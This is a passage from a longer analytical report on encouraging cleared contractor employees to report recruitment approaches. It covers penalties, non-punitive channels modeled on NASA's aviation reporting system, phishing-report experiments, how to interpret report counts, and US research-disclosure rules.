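In the model, penalties make silence less attractive. If the engineer values her clearance at 50 and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will discover her silence, the expected penalty is 5, which lowers her threshold for reporting from 20 to 15 percent. This helps, but much less than removing suspicion does, and it depends on the chance of discovery. That chance may be high for a marriage or a shared home, which an investigator can check. For a LinkedIn message that she deletes, it is close to zero, so a heavier penalty hardly matters.

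The same penalty discourages late reports. Suppose she said nothing after the first message and later reconsiders. To report now, she must admit that she broke the rule. If she expects to lose 30 by admitting it, then even though she loses 5 by staying silent, she will report only if she thinks the chance that the contact is a spy exceeds 45 percent. A rule that punishes late reports as severely as silence therefore encourages employees to report promptly but discourages those who did not from reporting later.

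The missing drug-test reports show that a written duty alone produces few reports, but a supporter of penalties can reply that nobody enforced it. There is some evidence that protecting employees who report helps. The share of federal employees who reported wrongdoing they had seen rose from 30 percent in 1983 to 50 percent in 1992. The survey researchers thought a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers might be part of the reason, but they did not test this, and programs that encouraged employees to speak up about problems were also introduced in those years.

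Penalties probably help most with disclosures of relationships, where the facts can be checked and the employee usually knows them from the start. They work poorly for reports of approaches, which depend on employees volunteering doubts that nobody else would discover. An agency that wants both kinds of report could keep the penalty for deliberate concealment and state that a late but voluntary report will count in the employee's favor, as Guideline E already allows when someone corrects an omission before an investigator raises it.

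## Reporting channels that do not punish the person who reports

In a *non-punitive* channel, an employer or agency promises not to penalize people for certain acts if they report them. The promise is of little use unless employees know which acts it covers and which penalties it rules out. When a stranger approaches an employee, the covered acts could sensibly include answering before suspecting anything, reporting late, and reporting someone who turns out to be harmless.

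People easily confuse this promise with others:

- *Anonymous* means that nobody knows who sent the report, including the person who receives it. If the company later works out who it was, anonymity alone does not stop it from dismissing her.
- *Confidential* means that the receiver knows the name but will disclose it only in stated circumstances.
- *No-fault* means that nobody faces a penalty for the event, however it comes to light.

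A non-punitive channel protects the radar engineer even if the whole company knows she reported. A no-fault rule would also protect her if a colleague exposed her payments first, so she would have much less reason to report them herself.

Her company cannot rule out every penalty itself, as the table shows.

| What she may fear | Who could rule it out |
|---|---|
| Discipline or dismissal | Her employer |
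| An adverse information report to DCSA | Nobody at the company, if the facts require one |
| Loss of her clearance | Government officials, who may give credit for prompt reporting but do not promise to |
| Prosecution | Federal prosecutors |

A facility security officer (FSO) who tells staff that nothing bad can come of a report is making promises on behalf of other people. The FSO can more honestly say that the company will not discipline anyone for the report or for an innocent reply, and explain what information the company must pass on.

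Protection from punishment should not cover lies, which waste investigators' time and can be crimes. It cannot cover passing classified information either, because the company then has to open an inquiry. It is harder to write a rule for payment, because fake consulting firms pay early and for harmless work. If the first payment ended protection, an engineer would lose it for accepting $400 for a paper based on public sources. A better rule would end protection when she takes money for non-public material, or takes any money after she begins to suspect the client. The company would have to judge from the messages when her suspicion began.

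### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-documented non-punitive reporting channel is in American aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

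The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and penalizes those who break its rules, set up a reporting program in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else, and in August it agreed that NASA would receive the reports. The new arrangement began operating in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

Anyone can file a report with NASA, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA uses if it has questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the proof of filing. Analysts also delete anything that could identify the reporter or the other people in the account.

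The FAA does not ask NASA for these reports, and a regulation bars it from using them in enforcement. But it may learn of the same event in another way and find that the pilot broke a rule. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will then impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot lacks qualification or competence.
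- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The waiver covers only the penalty, so the finding of a violation can stand. The waiver also does not bind the pilot's employer. Confidentiality has two exceptions: NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached. The FAA states that, apart from these exceptions, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

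NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots. The trade publication AIN (2025) put the 2025 average at 11,000 a month. Pilots probably file some of these reports to protect themselves, because a few minutes' work can save them from a suspension.

Reporters can see that NASA uses their reports. It issued 36 safety alerts in February 2026, keeps a public database of reports without names, and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter that is read more than 1.5 million times a year. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule. Railroads and hospitals have adopted similar channels. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

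### Why espionage reports need names

A confusing landing procedure is dangerous no matter who is flying, so safety analysts can usually delete names from reports without losing much. Counterintelligence officers, however, need the recruiter's name, address and payment account, and often the employee's help as well. Only the GE Aviation engineer could keep answering Yanjun Xu's messages, and Ron Hansen would not have met a stranger at the airport to look at secret documents. Even under NASA's rules, a report of a recruitment attempt would not stay anonymous, because trying to obtain secrets may be a crime.

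Not everyone who handles a report needs the employee's name. To notice that six companies have received the same consulting offer, analysts need the sender's details, the wording and the component each company makes. In a confidential but not anonymous channel, one office could hold the employees' names, give analysts numbered reports, and go back to an employee if a pattern appeared.

NASA's independence is harder to copy. NASA receives reports but has no power over the people who send them, and cleared contractors appear to have no equivalent. An employee's report usually goes to an FSO, who must also report adverse information about her, and then to DCSA, which inspects her company. Adding an independent office between the employee and the investigators could cause delay when an approach may need a quick response.

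The practice of returning a strip would be easy to copy. If the engineer received a dated receipt for her report, she could prove years later that she had reported promptly, which counts in her favor under the clearance guidelines. At present she may have to rely on her former company's records.

### The Pentagon's "non-incident" reports

The Defense Department tried to make some disclosures less threatening by changing how security staff classify them. Its memo *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020), signed on 2 November by the under secretary for intelligence and security, requires security staff to submit worrying conduct, certain mental health matters and foreign state-backed cryptocurrency as incident reports. They must submit foreign contacts, foreign travel, and spouses or live-in partners with foreign citizenship as "non-incident reports", which officials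 are not to treat as "inherently derogatory".

A soldier who reports a Portuguese girlfriend therefore does not have an incident report to explain. However, the word "inherently" leaves officials free to decide that a particular girlfriend is a concern. Both kinds of report go to an adjudication facility, which makes clearance decisions, so despite the new label, the people who receive the information also judge the soldier. Security managers also may not mitigate derogatory information themselves.

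The memo suits disclosures of relationships better than reports of suspicious approaches. A suspicious message from a foreign recruiter could be reported as a foreign contact, but no category clearly fits an American recruiter who asks odd questions. A security manager might file that report under worrying conduct, the nearest heading, even though the conduct was the recruiter's and not the employee's.

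The memo does not apply to contractors in the industrial security program "unless applied by contract", so the radar engineer cannot rely on the label unless her company's government contract includes it. Her company could use the same distinction in its own files, but DCSA would not have to follow it. A government customer that wants contractors to report more freely could add the provision to its contracts at little cost.

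### What happened when employees had a report button

Researchers have tested easy reporting with phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a malicious file or entering a password. Companies send their own staff harmless imitations, so researchers know who received one and who reported it, information they lack for contacts by real recruiters.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months from July 2019. The company added a report button to its email program and sent each participant eight imitation phishing emails. The researchers randomly chose who saw warnings on the emails, who saw a training page after falling for one, and who received full feedback on reports.

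Participants reported 11,035 of 117,864 imitation emails, or about 9 percent. Staff who used computers for varied office work reported 22 percent, while branch staff who mostly used one specialized program reported 7.6 percent. The reporting rate stayed steady throughout, with no sign that people tired of reporting. On average, about 10 percent of reports came within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. A few quick reports are therefore enough for a security office to warn the other recipients of a mass email, even if most of them do not report it.

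The extra work was modest. More than 21,000 employees, including some outside the experiment, had the button, and together they reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. About half were harmless. Software sorted most of the reported emails, leaving staff to assess 689, about 1.5 a day.

Employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email later reported more than those who did not. This supports giving feedback, but less strongly than the random assignment suggests, because everyone in the first group had identified at least one malicious email, while the second group included people who had only reported legitimate ones. Some of the difference may therefore reflect skill or interest.

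The button's checkbox, which lets people admit that they opened the link or attachment, is especially relevant to late reporting. Among participants who fell for an email and did not see the training page, 6 percent reported it at once, and nearly all of them ticked the box. People who report a mistake will evidently admit it when doing so takes one click. The other 94 percent may not have realized they had made a mistake.

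*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes a later ETH experiment on rewards and warnings. Over six weeks, the researchers sent three imitation phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and promised some of them a box of chocolate for a correct report. The promise did not measurably raise reporting. Interviewees mostly saw reporting as a duty, and one said, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing." But only a few interviewees remembered the offer, so the experiment was a weak test of rewards in general.

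In the same experiment, some employees who failed a test received a warning email copied to their manager. Among people who had failed at least once, 14 percent of those who got the warning failed exactly two tests, compared with 24 percent of those who received no warning, training or reward. This shows that reminders with a threat can make people more careful about what they open, but not that threats make people report their own mistakes. The training page, which carried no explicit threat, did about as well at keeping people from entering their passwords.

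*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low reporting rate across 17 campaigns of imitation emails sent to 19,341 university faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients reported 5.6 percent of the emails and clicked on 12.5 percent. People who had reported one imitation email reported the next 43 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. Some people are more conscientious than others, so this gap does not show that a first report creates a habit. Employees who clicked were less likely to keep clicking in later campaigns if the page they landed on explicitly urged them to report.

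Training may also raise reporting. Verizon found in its 2025 breach report that recently trained users reported about 21 percent of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5 percent, according to a summary by DomainTools. Employers that frequently train their staff may also differ in other ways, so training may not account for the whole gap.

### How far the email results apply to recruiters

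In these experiments, most imitation emails went unreported even though reporting took almost no effort and cast little suspicion on the employee. This was partly because many people never opened them. In the university campaigns that tracked opening, staff opened 35 percent of the emails. Employees who distrust their security office have an additional reason not to report a recruiter, which a reporting button does not remove.

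Recruitment also takes longer than phishing and is harder to recognize. If a phishing email looks suspicious, it does so when it arrives, while the first message from a consulting firm may look like ordinary business and become suspicious only weeks later. The recruiter may also contact the employee through a personal LinkedIn account or phone, where the company has no report button. Software can inspect a link, but a person has to read the conversation to judge whether a question about radar was odd.

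Pretexting, in which an attacker invents a scenario to gain a person's trust, resembles recruitment more than ordinary phishing does. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers got in through pretexting in 6 percent of breaches and through phishing in 16 percent. Simulated attacks by voice, text and similar channels had a median success rate 40 percent higher than those by email, though the comparison rests on only 35 such campaigns. Email tests may understate how easily a caller can fool the same employees.

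The email results support making reporting easy, giving feedback and sending regular reminders, and they provide some evidence that reports will not overwhelm the office that receives them. They do not show how often employees would report real recruiters, or whether anyone would admit to taking money.

### How to build the channel

If the radar engineer's company wants her to report the $400 offer on the day it arrives, it could put a report button in its email program and publish one telephone number for everything else, including screenshots from a personal phone. The first report should need only the message, the sender's details and whether she has replied. She should not have to decide whether the sender is foreign or which regulation applies.

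The facility security officer should ask about money in a conversation, not on the reporting form. A checkbox works for a mistaken click, but ticking "I was paid" could create adverse information before anyone has explained the consequences. Before asking, the officer should tell the employee what the company must pass on and, if she may have broken the law, that she can see a lawyer first.

A person should reply to the employee within a day, because the recruiter may already be waiting for her answer and an automatic acknowledgment can't tell her what to do next. The reply should tell her whether to stop writing to the recruiter, ask her to keep the messages, and give her a dated receipt and a name to call. No study has compared replying within one day with replying within three, but a fast reply also shows her that someone read the report.

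Whoever replies to an employee's report should have no say over her pay, promotion or dismissal, and should not tell her manager without a reason. The company should keep reports of recruitment approaches out of personnel files. It cannot separate them completely from clearance decisions, because the regulation requires it to report adverse information, but it can send her account of the recruiter as a suspicious contact report and report only those facts about her conduct that the rules require. In a small firm where the FSO is also her boss, the company should give her the contact details of DCSA's counterintelligence representative from the start.

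The employee who reported then needs feedback. The company may never learn whether the client was a spy, but it can tell her that it sent the report to DCSA, and later that another employee received the same offer. For the rest of the staff, it can print short accounts of reports without names, as NASA's newsletter does.

### An amnesty for late reports

Employees who miss the first chance to report need a reason to report later. Aviation offers a precedent for a more forgiving deadline. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report*, a column from a pilots' association, explains that pilots once had to file within 10 days of the flight. The FAA relaxed that rule in 2011, and the 10 days can now run from when the pilot became aware of the violation or should have. Similarly, an engineer could read a security bulletin and only then realize that last year's client was probably a front.

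An employer could promise not to discipline employees for reporting late if they report within 10 days of that realization, before anyone confronts them, and tell the whole story. The promise would cover the delay but not any secrets sold in the meantime. Employees would also have to believe the promise. In the earlier model, the penalty the employee expected for admitting the delay raised her threshold for reporting from 15 to 45 percent. An amnesty she trusted would bring it back to 15 percent.

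The main objection to an amnesty is that it protects the guilty. A spy who suspects an investigation could file a late report, present the contact as innocent and claim protection. Kevin Mallory and Hansen both reported Chinese contacts while hiding what they had done. An amnesty also weakens the incentive to report promptly, since an employee could wait to see how much the client pays before reporting.

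The first part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because neither man told the whole story, so this amnesty would not have saved either of them. Their reports still gave investigators claims to check, which makes even a late report from a guilty employee more useful than silence.

Deliberate delay is a more serious problem, because an employer can rarely prove when someone became suspicious. The FAA's "should have been aware" standard helps, since an employer could count the reporting period from the first request for non-public information, regardless of when the employee says she became suspicious. A limit of one amnesty every five years, borrowed from the aviation rule's condition on past violations, would deter repeated delay. Some employees would still escape a reprimand they deserved. No agency appears to have published a trial of such an amnesty for approach reports, so nobody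 knows how many late reports it would bring in.

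## What the number of reports says about a security program

Suppose the radar engineer's company sets up a report button, answers every report within a day and promises an amnesty for late ones. A year later the facility security officer (FSO) has 250 reports on file, up from 100, and the chief executive asks whether the program is working. The rise might mean that staff trust the reporting channel, that more recruiters are writing to them, or that they have started forwarding spam. DCSA has the same difficulty interpreting its national totals.

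### The official totals

DCSA and its predecessor have published how many reports they received and, for some years, how many of those analysts judged to be of real concern.

| Fiscal year | Reports received | Judged to be of concern | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | over 39,000 | – | – |
| 2018 | nearly 50,000 | 6,026 | 12% |
| 2021 | nearly 24,000 | "thousands" | – |
| 2022 | over 26,000 | – | – |
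| 2024 | over 32,000 | about 2,700 | 8% |

The first column of totals includes many reports that analysts discard, such as the email or credit card scams that DCSA mentioned in its account of fiscal 2015. The fall in yield from 12 to 8 percent doesn't show that contractors' reports got worse, because DCSA raised its threshold for counting an incident between those years.

Officials have also given higher yields. In August 2025, DCSA's director, David Cattler, said the agency had received more than 32,000 reports the year before and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*. That is a yield of 9 to 13 percent. An official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* cited 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports, or 13 to 17 percent. Neither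 account defines "serious" or "credible", so these yields may be based on a looser test than the published one.

The 2024 total, which ALXnow described as a surge, was a third higher than the 2021 total but lower than the 2015 total and far below the 2018 total. The pandemic, which stopped many visits and trade shows, may explain part of the drop between 2018 and 2021. DCSA may also have counted different things in the two years, since it wrote of reports of "suspicious activities" in 2018, while HSToday gives the 2021 total as reports of "suspicious contacts".

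With roughly 12,500 to 13,000 cleared facilities, the 2024 total is about 2.5 reports per facility and one counted incident for every five facilities. With averages this small, a single facility's count is nearly useless for judging its security program. If every facility expected 2.5 reports a year and they arrived independently, about 8 percent of facilities, or about 1,000, would still file none in a given year by chance. Real facilities range from one-person firms to very large plants, so the number with no reports is probably much higher. An inspector can therefore learn very little from the fact that a small contractor filed no reports last year.

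The agency also published a figure for fiscal 2015 that comes closer to measuring results. Using contractors' reports and working with other agencies, it identified 1,020 subjects of operations or investigations. That is one subject for every 38 reports, but it doesn't mean that one report in 38 led to a subject, because several reports can concern the same subject.

### Four things that move the count

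A simple formula separates the causes of a rise or fall:

**R = A × d × p + F**

- **R** is the number of reports.
- **A** is the number of real approaches to staff.
- **d** is the share of those approaches that staff notice as odd.
- **p** is the share of noticed approaches that staff report.
- **F** is the number of reports about harmless people and messages.

The reporting rate is d × p. Suppose that recruiters made 200 approaches at the FSO's company in each of the two years, and that a campaign between those years made staff more willing to report everything.

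| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Real approaches (A) | 200 | 200 |
| Share noticed (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of those reported (p) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Harmless reports (F) | 60 | 190 |
| All reports (R) | 100 | 250 |
| Real approaches reported | 40 | 60 |
| Yield | 40% | 24% |

Reports rose by 150 percent, but the number of real approaches that staff reported rose by only 50 percent, so the company now learns of 20 more recruiters a year. A chief executive who looks only at the total will think the campaign did three times as well as it did, and one who looks only at the share of reports that were real will think it failed.

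Those 20 came with 130 extra harmless reports, or 6.5 for each real one. If the FSO needs 20 minutes to deal with a harmless report, that is about 43 hours of work, which seems worthwhile to detect 20 recruiters. DCSA has less time to spare. According to GAO, the officials who inspect contractors also receive their suspicious contact reports, and in fiscal 2024 DCSA had 293 industrial security staff in the field. That is about 110 reports each, in addition to inspections, though counterintelligence staff share the screening.

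The formula also shows that different changes can produce the same total. The company's total would rise from 100 reports to 140 if recruiters doubled their approaches to 400, if staff reported 80 percent of the approaches they noticed instead of 40 percent, or if they sent in 40 more harmless messages. The yield would rise to 57 percent in the first two cases and fall to 29 percent in the third. The yield can therefore reveal a surge in harmless reports, but it can't distinguish a growing threat from a workforce more willing to report. The FSO may not know the yield, because DCSA doesn't have to tell a contractor what became of its reports.

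It is also hard to define what counts as an approach. Cattler said that one Fortune 100 defense contractor deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month, or 780,000 a year. That is about 24 times the number of reports DCSA received from all contractors combined. If every malicious email is an approach, the reporting rate is close to zero, but this is no cause for concern. A company has to decide which approaches to count before it can calculate a rate, and should preferably leave out messages blocked by software.

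### The hospital wards with more recorded errors

Hospitals have struggled with this problem longer than security offices have, and have studied it much more. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations learn, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors than badly led ones. Her 1996 study, summarized in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found more recorded errors in the units whose staff rated their nurse manager highly.

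The study covered eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

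Edmondson thought it more likely that staff under good managers were more willing to reveal mistakes than that good managers caused them. Her best evidence is that coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts. The weaker correlation could easily be chance in a sample of eight. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

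Edmondson studied only eight units, and her direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation of 0.55, which missed her threshold for significance. She also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. But she could partly check what staff volunteered against the charts. A security office has no similar check, because nobody records the conversations engineers have with recruiters.

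Much larger studies have supported the warning about counts. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. For 2011, it compared each hospital trust's reporting rate with its death rate, adjusted for the kinds of patients treated, and found essentially no correlation (−0.01). Trusts filed somewhat more reports when staff said their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat fewer when staff said it punished people (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but they fit the view that the count depends partly on how staff expect their employer to treat them. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

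NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) now gives a similar warning about hospital incident rates. In the first three months of the year, rates at general hospital trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. According to the publication, a low rate may reflect under-recording, and a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

Researchers know less about what produces an open culture, and whether it always raises the number of reports. *Psychological safety* is people's belief that they can speak up without suffering for it. In *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses*, it had the strongest link to reporting of all the factors studied, though the whole model explained only 28 percent of the differences in reporting between nurses. But *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili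 and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies and could draw no clear conclusion. Two of the nine found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher. Those teams may have made fewer mistakes, or may have talked them over without filing reports.

Another study in the review found that physicians in a radiation oncology department felt safer than colleagues in other professions but used the reporting system less. Senior engineers might likewise delete an odd message because they are confident they can handle it. An FSO should therefore be as careful about praising a high count as about criticizing a low one.

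### Simulated approaches

A security office can estimate its reporting rate by making the approaches itself, as companies did in the phishing experiments. Suppose the radar company sends an invented consulting offer to 300 randomly chosen employees, and 45 report it. The reporting rate in this sample is 15 percent. Because chance determined who was chosen, the rate for the whole company may differ, but it is probably between about 11 and 19 percent.

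That range limits what the company can conclude from the next test. If 60 of 300 employees report the offer a year later, the rate has risen to 20 percent, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 900 employees in each test, the same rise would be hard to attribute to chance. A firm with 30 staff can't learn much this way, because five reports out of 30 are compatible with any true rate from about 7 to 34 percent.

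The test also gives a rough idea of how many real approaches the company misses. If DCSA confirmed 30 of its reports as real last year and staff report 15 percent of approaches, recruiters made about 200. The uncertainty in the test alone puts the total anywhere from about 160 to 270. The estimate also assumes that staff report real recruiters as often as invented ones. They probably report a smaller share of the real ones, which are harder to recognize, so the true number is probably higher.

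A false job offer is crueler than a false parcel notice because an employee who is short of money may spend her evenings on the sample paper or tell her family that she has found better work. Her reply may also show her employer that she wants to leave. Recruiters exploit these hopes, so supporters of realistic tests can argue that a test that avoids them measures the wrong thing. But the company mainly wants to know whether people report the first message, and it can learn that without prolonging the deception. It should end the test at the first reply, explain what happened the same day, and never offer money or ask for real information. The FBI had reason to send an undercover agent to Candace Claiborne's door, but an employer testing 300 people at random has no such reason to find out which of them would take a bribe.

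When a company tests whether employees report suspicious contacts, choosing them at random is fairer and makes the reporting rate meaningful. If it sent offers from an invented firm in Shanghai only to employees with relatives in China, it would be testing their loyalty, and they would soon work that out. Staff should know in advance that the company runs such tests, although the warning will make them a little more alert and raise the reporting rate.

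Managers should see only group results from these tests. If an employee is reprimanded for missing an imitation recruiter, she and her colleagues will have another reason to avoid the security office when a real recruiter writes. The FSO also has to keep the imitation offers out of the company's reports to DCSA, or they could be counted nationally as foreign targeting. Whoever replies to an employee's report should say at once whether the company sent the message. Otherwise people will start to dismiss real approaches as tests.

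### Time, spread and knowledge

The FSO can also use existing company records to check, for example, how long employees take to report a recruiter's first message and whether any money had changed hands by then. A company that usually hears within two days can act before an employee has anything to hide.

The median reporting delay leaves out everyone who never reports, and an amnesty can distort it. Suppose a company had ten reports that each took about three days, and its amnesty brings in 12 more about contacts from the previous year. The median delay jumps from three days to many months, even though the company is now better informed. The FSO should therefore list late reports separately. Changes to the reporting system can also affect the figure. The median delay in recording English hospital incidents fell from 20 days under the old national system to zero in early 2026, according to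 NHS England, because hospitals no longer had to extract and upload their records by hand.

The spread of reports across teams shows where the channel may not be working. According to NHS England, 100 percent of hospital and other trusts recorded at least one incident in early 2026, but only 9 percent of family doctors' practices did. It is unlikely that the other 91 percent had nothing to record. If all 100 of the radar company's reports came from three of its 25 teams, the FSO should visit the other 22.

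One year without reports is weak evidence about a small team. A team that normally files two reports a year has about a 14 percent chance of filing none in a given year, but less than a 1 percent chance of filing none for three years in a row. A lack of reports can also have an innocent cause, such as inexperience. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a 2026 study of surgical departments, found that more experienced staff were more likely to have reported an incident in the past year, perhaps because they recognized more of them. A team of recent graduates may need examples of odd messages more than reassurance.

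The cheapest measure is to ask a random sample of staff, "Who would you tell if a stranger offered you money for a paper about your field?" The question should be open-ended, since people can guess from a list. The English health service similarly asks its staff about reporting and speaking up in a yearly survey. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), 729,423 people took part in the 2025 round, and many of the answers on these subjects showed little improvement.

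Employees who know whom to tell may still not report, and the surgical study notes that staff can think well of safety at their hospital and still report little. But an employee who can't name anyone to tell almost certainly won't report. Asking employees whom they would report to also tests training better than attendance does. GAO reports that government and contractor staff completed 677,748 industrial security courses in fiscal 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of them could name their facility security officer afterward.

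### When the count becomes a target

A measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it, which economists call Goodhart's law. *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, a study of the shipping industry, describes organizations that set targets for the number of safety reports and warns that crews may then become preoccupied with "reporting for the sake of reporting".

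If the radar company promised its board 250 reports, the easiest way to reach the target would be to raise F. If staff forwarded every misdirected résumé and clumsy sales email, the company could go from 100 reports to 250 without learning of another recruiter. The yield would fall to 16 percent, and DCSA would have to sort the extra reports.

A target for the yield does a different kind of harm, because the FSO could meet it by holding back doubtful reports. Suppose the FSO sends only the 50 most convincing of the original 100, and 35 of those are real. The yield rises from 40 to 70 percent, but DCSA never sees five real approaches, any of which might have matched a report from another company. Holding back reports could also break the regulation. A target for fewer reports would be worse, since the hospital unit where the nurse felt "on trial" would score well on it. Even the results of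 simulated approaches are easy to manipulate, because the security office can make the offers more obviously false each year.

An informal target can form even without a quota. Because DCSA has asked contractors for more reports, an FSO who expects an inspection may conclude that more is better. DCSA could correct that impression by telling each large contractor what share of its reports proved useful and, where the share is low, what the useful ones had in common. It would need better tools to do this for a region. GAO found in 2026 that DCSA had not developed the analytic capabilities its field staff need to identify the most significant regional trends.

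Companies and DCSA can make manipulation harder by looking at several measures together. Padding the count with spam lowers the yield and doesn't change the result of a simulated approach. Holding back doubtful reports raises the yield, but it also makes the FSO's log of staff reports longer than the list of reports the company sent to DCSA. An inspector can compare the two during an ordinary visit, without using statistics.

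## Research disclosure rules and foreign-born scientists

A university chemist without a clearance has no duty to report a recruiter who offers her $400 for a paper. But if the US government funds her research, she must disclose her foreign posts, foreign funding and any foreign recruitment program she has joined. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department prosecuted scientists over incomplete disclosures, and researchers have since studied how other scientists reacted. Those studies are the best available evidence of a *chilling effect*, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear how officials will apply a rule to them, though nobody has measured this effect among clearance holders.

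### What researchers must disclose

The central document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* 33, or NSPM-33, from January 2021. It told agencies that fund research to require four kinds of disclosure:

- jobs and affiliations with organizations
- positions and appointments, including unpaid and honorary ones
- "other support", which means money, laboratory space, equipment, staff or anything else that helps the person's research
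- participation in, or applications to, foreign-sponsored programs, including *talent programs*, which recruit scientists and students for a foreign government or institution

Lead researchers and other key staff on a grant must disclose all four, and so must the agencies' own program officers and scientists. Grant reviewers do not have to disclose other support. Researchers must update their disclosures at least once a year and list American support as well as foreign.

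Suppose a university in Shanghai gives the chemist an unpaid honorary chair and lends her a microscope every summer. She must disclose both, along with a visiting student in her laboratory whose salary comes from a Chinese scholarship. She does not have to disclose her closest friend in Shanghai, though a clearance holder would have to report that friend. She must disclose an application to a talent program, but the memorandum does not cover an invitation she turned down. Research disclosure therefore has no equivalent of an approach report, and the government learns little from it about recruiters whom scientists refuse.

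Congress wrote the duty to disclose funding into section 6605 of title 42 of the U.S. Code. A researcher has no clearance to lose, so the penalties target funding. The law lets an agency stop funding a person who fails to disclose, bar them from government funding, or refer the case to its inspector general or to law enforcement. Prosecutors can then use the false-statements law under which Kevin Mallory and Shapour Moinian were convicted.

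The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars key staff on federal grants from "malign" talent programs and requires them to certify that they do not belong to one. According to *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program*, Northwestern University's summary for its researchers, a program is malign if a country of concern sponsors it and it has at least one of several features, such as the unauthorized transfer of unpublished information, a contract the scientist cannot terminate, or a failure to disclose participation. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the Secretary of State adds. The U.S. Code exempts open scientific exchange, such as conference talks, and advising or recommending a foreign student. It also exempts earlier awards from the certification.

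### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The table draws mostly on *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), an overview by the Association of American Universities (AAU), and on the agencies' notices.

| Date | Agency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Recipients must keep copies of foreign contracts for inspection, and key staff must take security training |
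| January 2026 | Defense Department | Ban on collaborating with, or using equipment from, listed Chinese military companies |
| 8 May 2026 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Its system rejects applications that do not use the government's common disclosure forms |
| 25 May 2026 | NIH | Key staff must certify that they have taken security training |
| August to October 2026 | Defense Department | Audits of 30 universities' foreign partnerships |

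In *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), NSF also reserves the right to use analytical tools to look for information that researchers left out. Such tools can compare a form with published papers, so a forgotten affiliation is now easier to find. The new requirements do not cover awards made before they took effect, according to NSF's *Policies and Procedures*.

The common forms should reduce confusion, because a scientist with grants from two agencies no longer has to learn two definitions of support. But NIH (2026) postponed enforcement after technical problems put a "severe burden" on applicants. NIH's *Announcement of Upcoming System Enforcement of Common Forms* (2026) then set the May dates. NSF postponed its new guide to grant rules and is publishing changes separately (*Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2026), so researchers have to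 piece the current rules together.

*Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026), an article for research administrators, argues that the certifications have moved liability from institutions to individuals, who must now acknowledge that they can be liable for violating federal law. According to a table by COGR, an association of research institutions, a university mainly certifies that it told its staff about their obligations.

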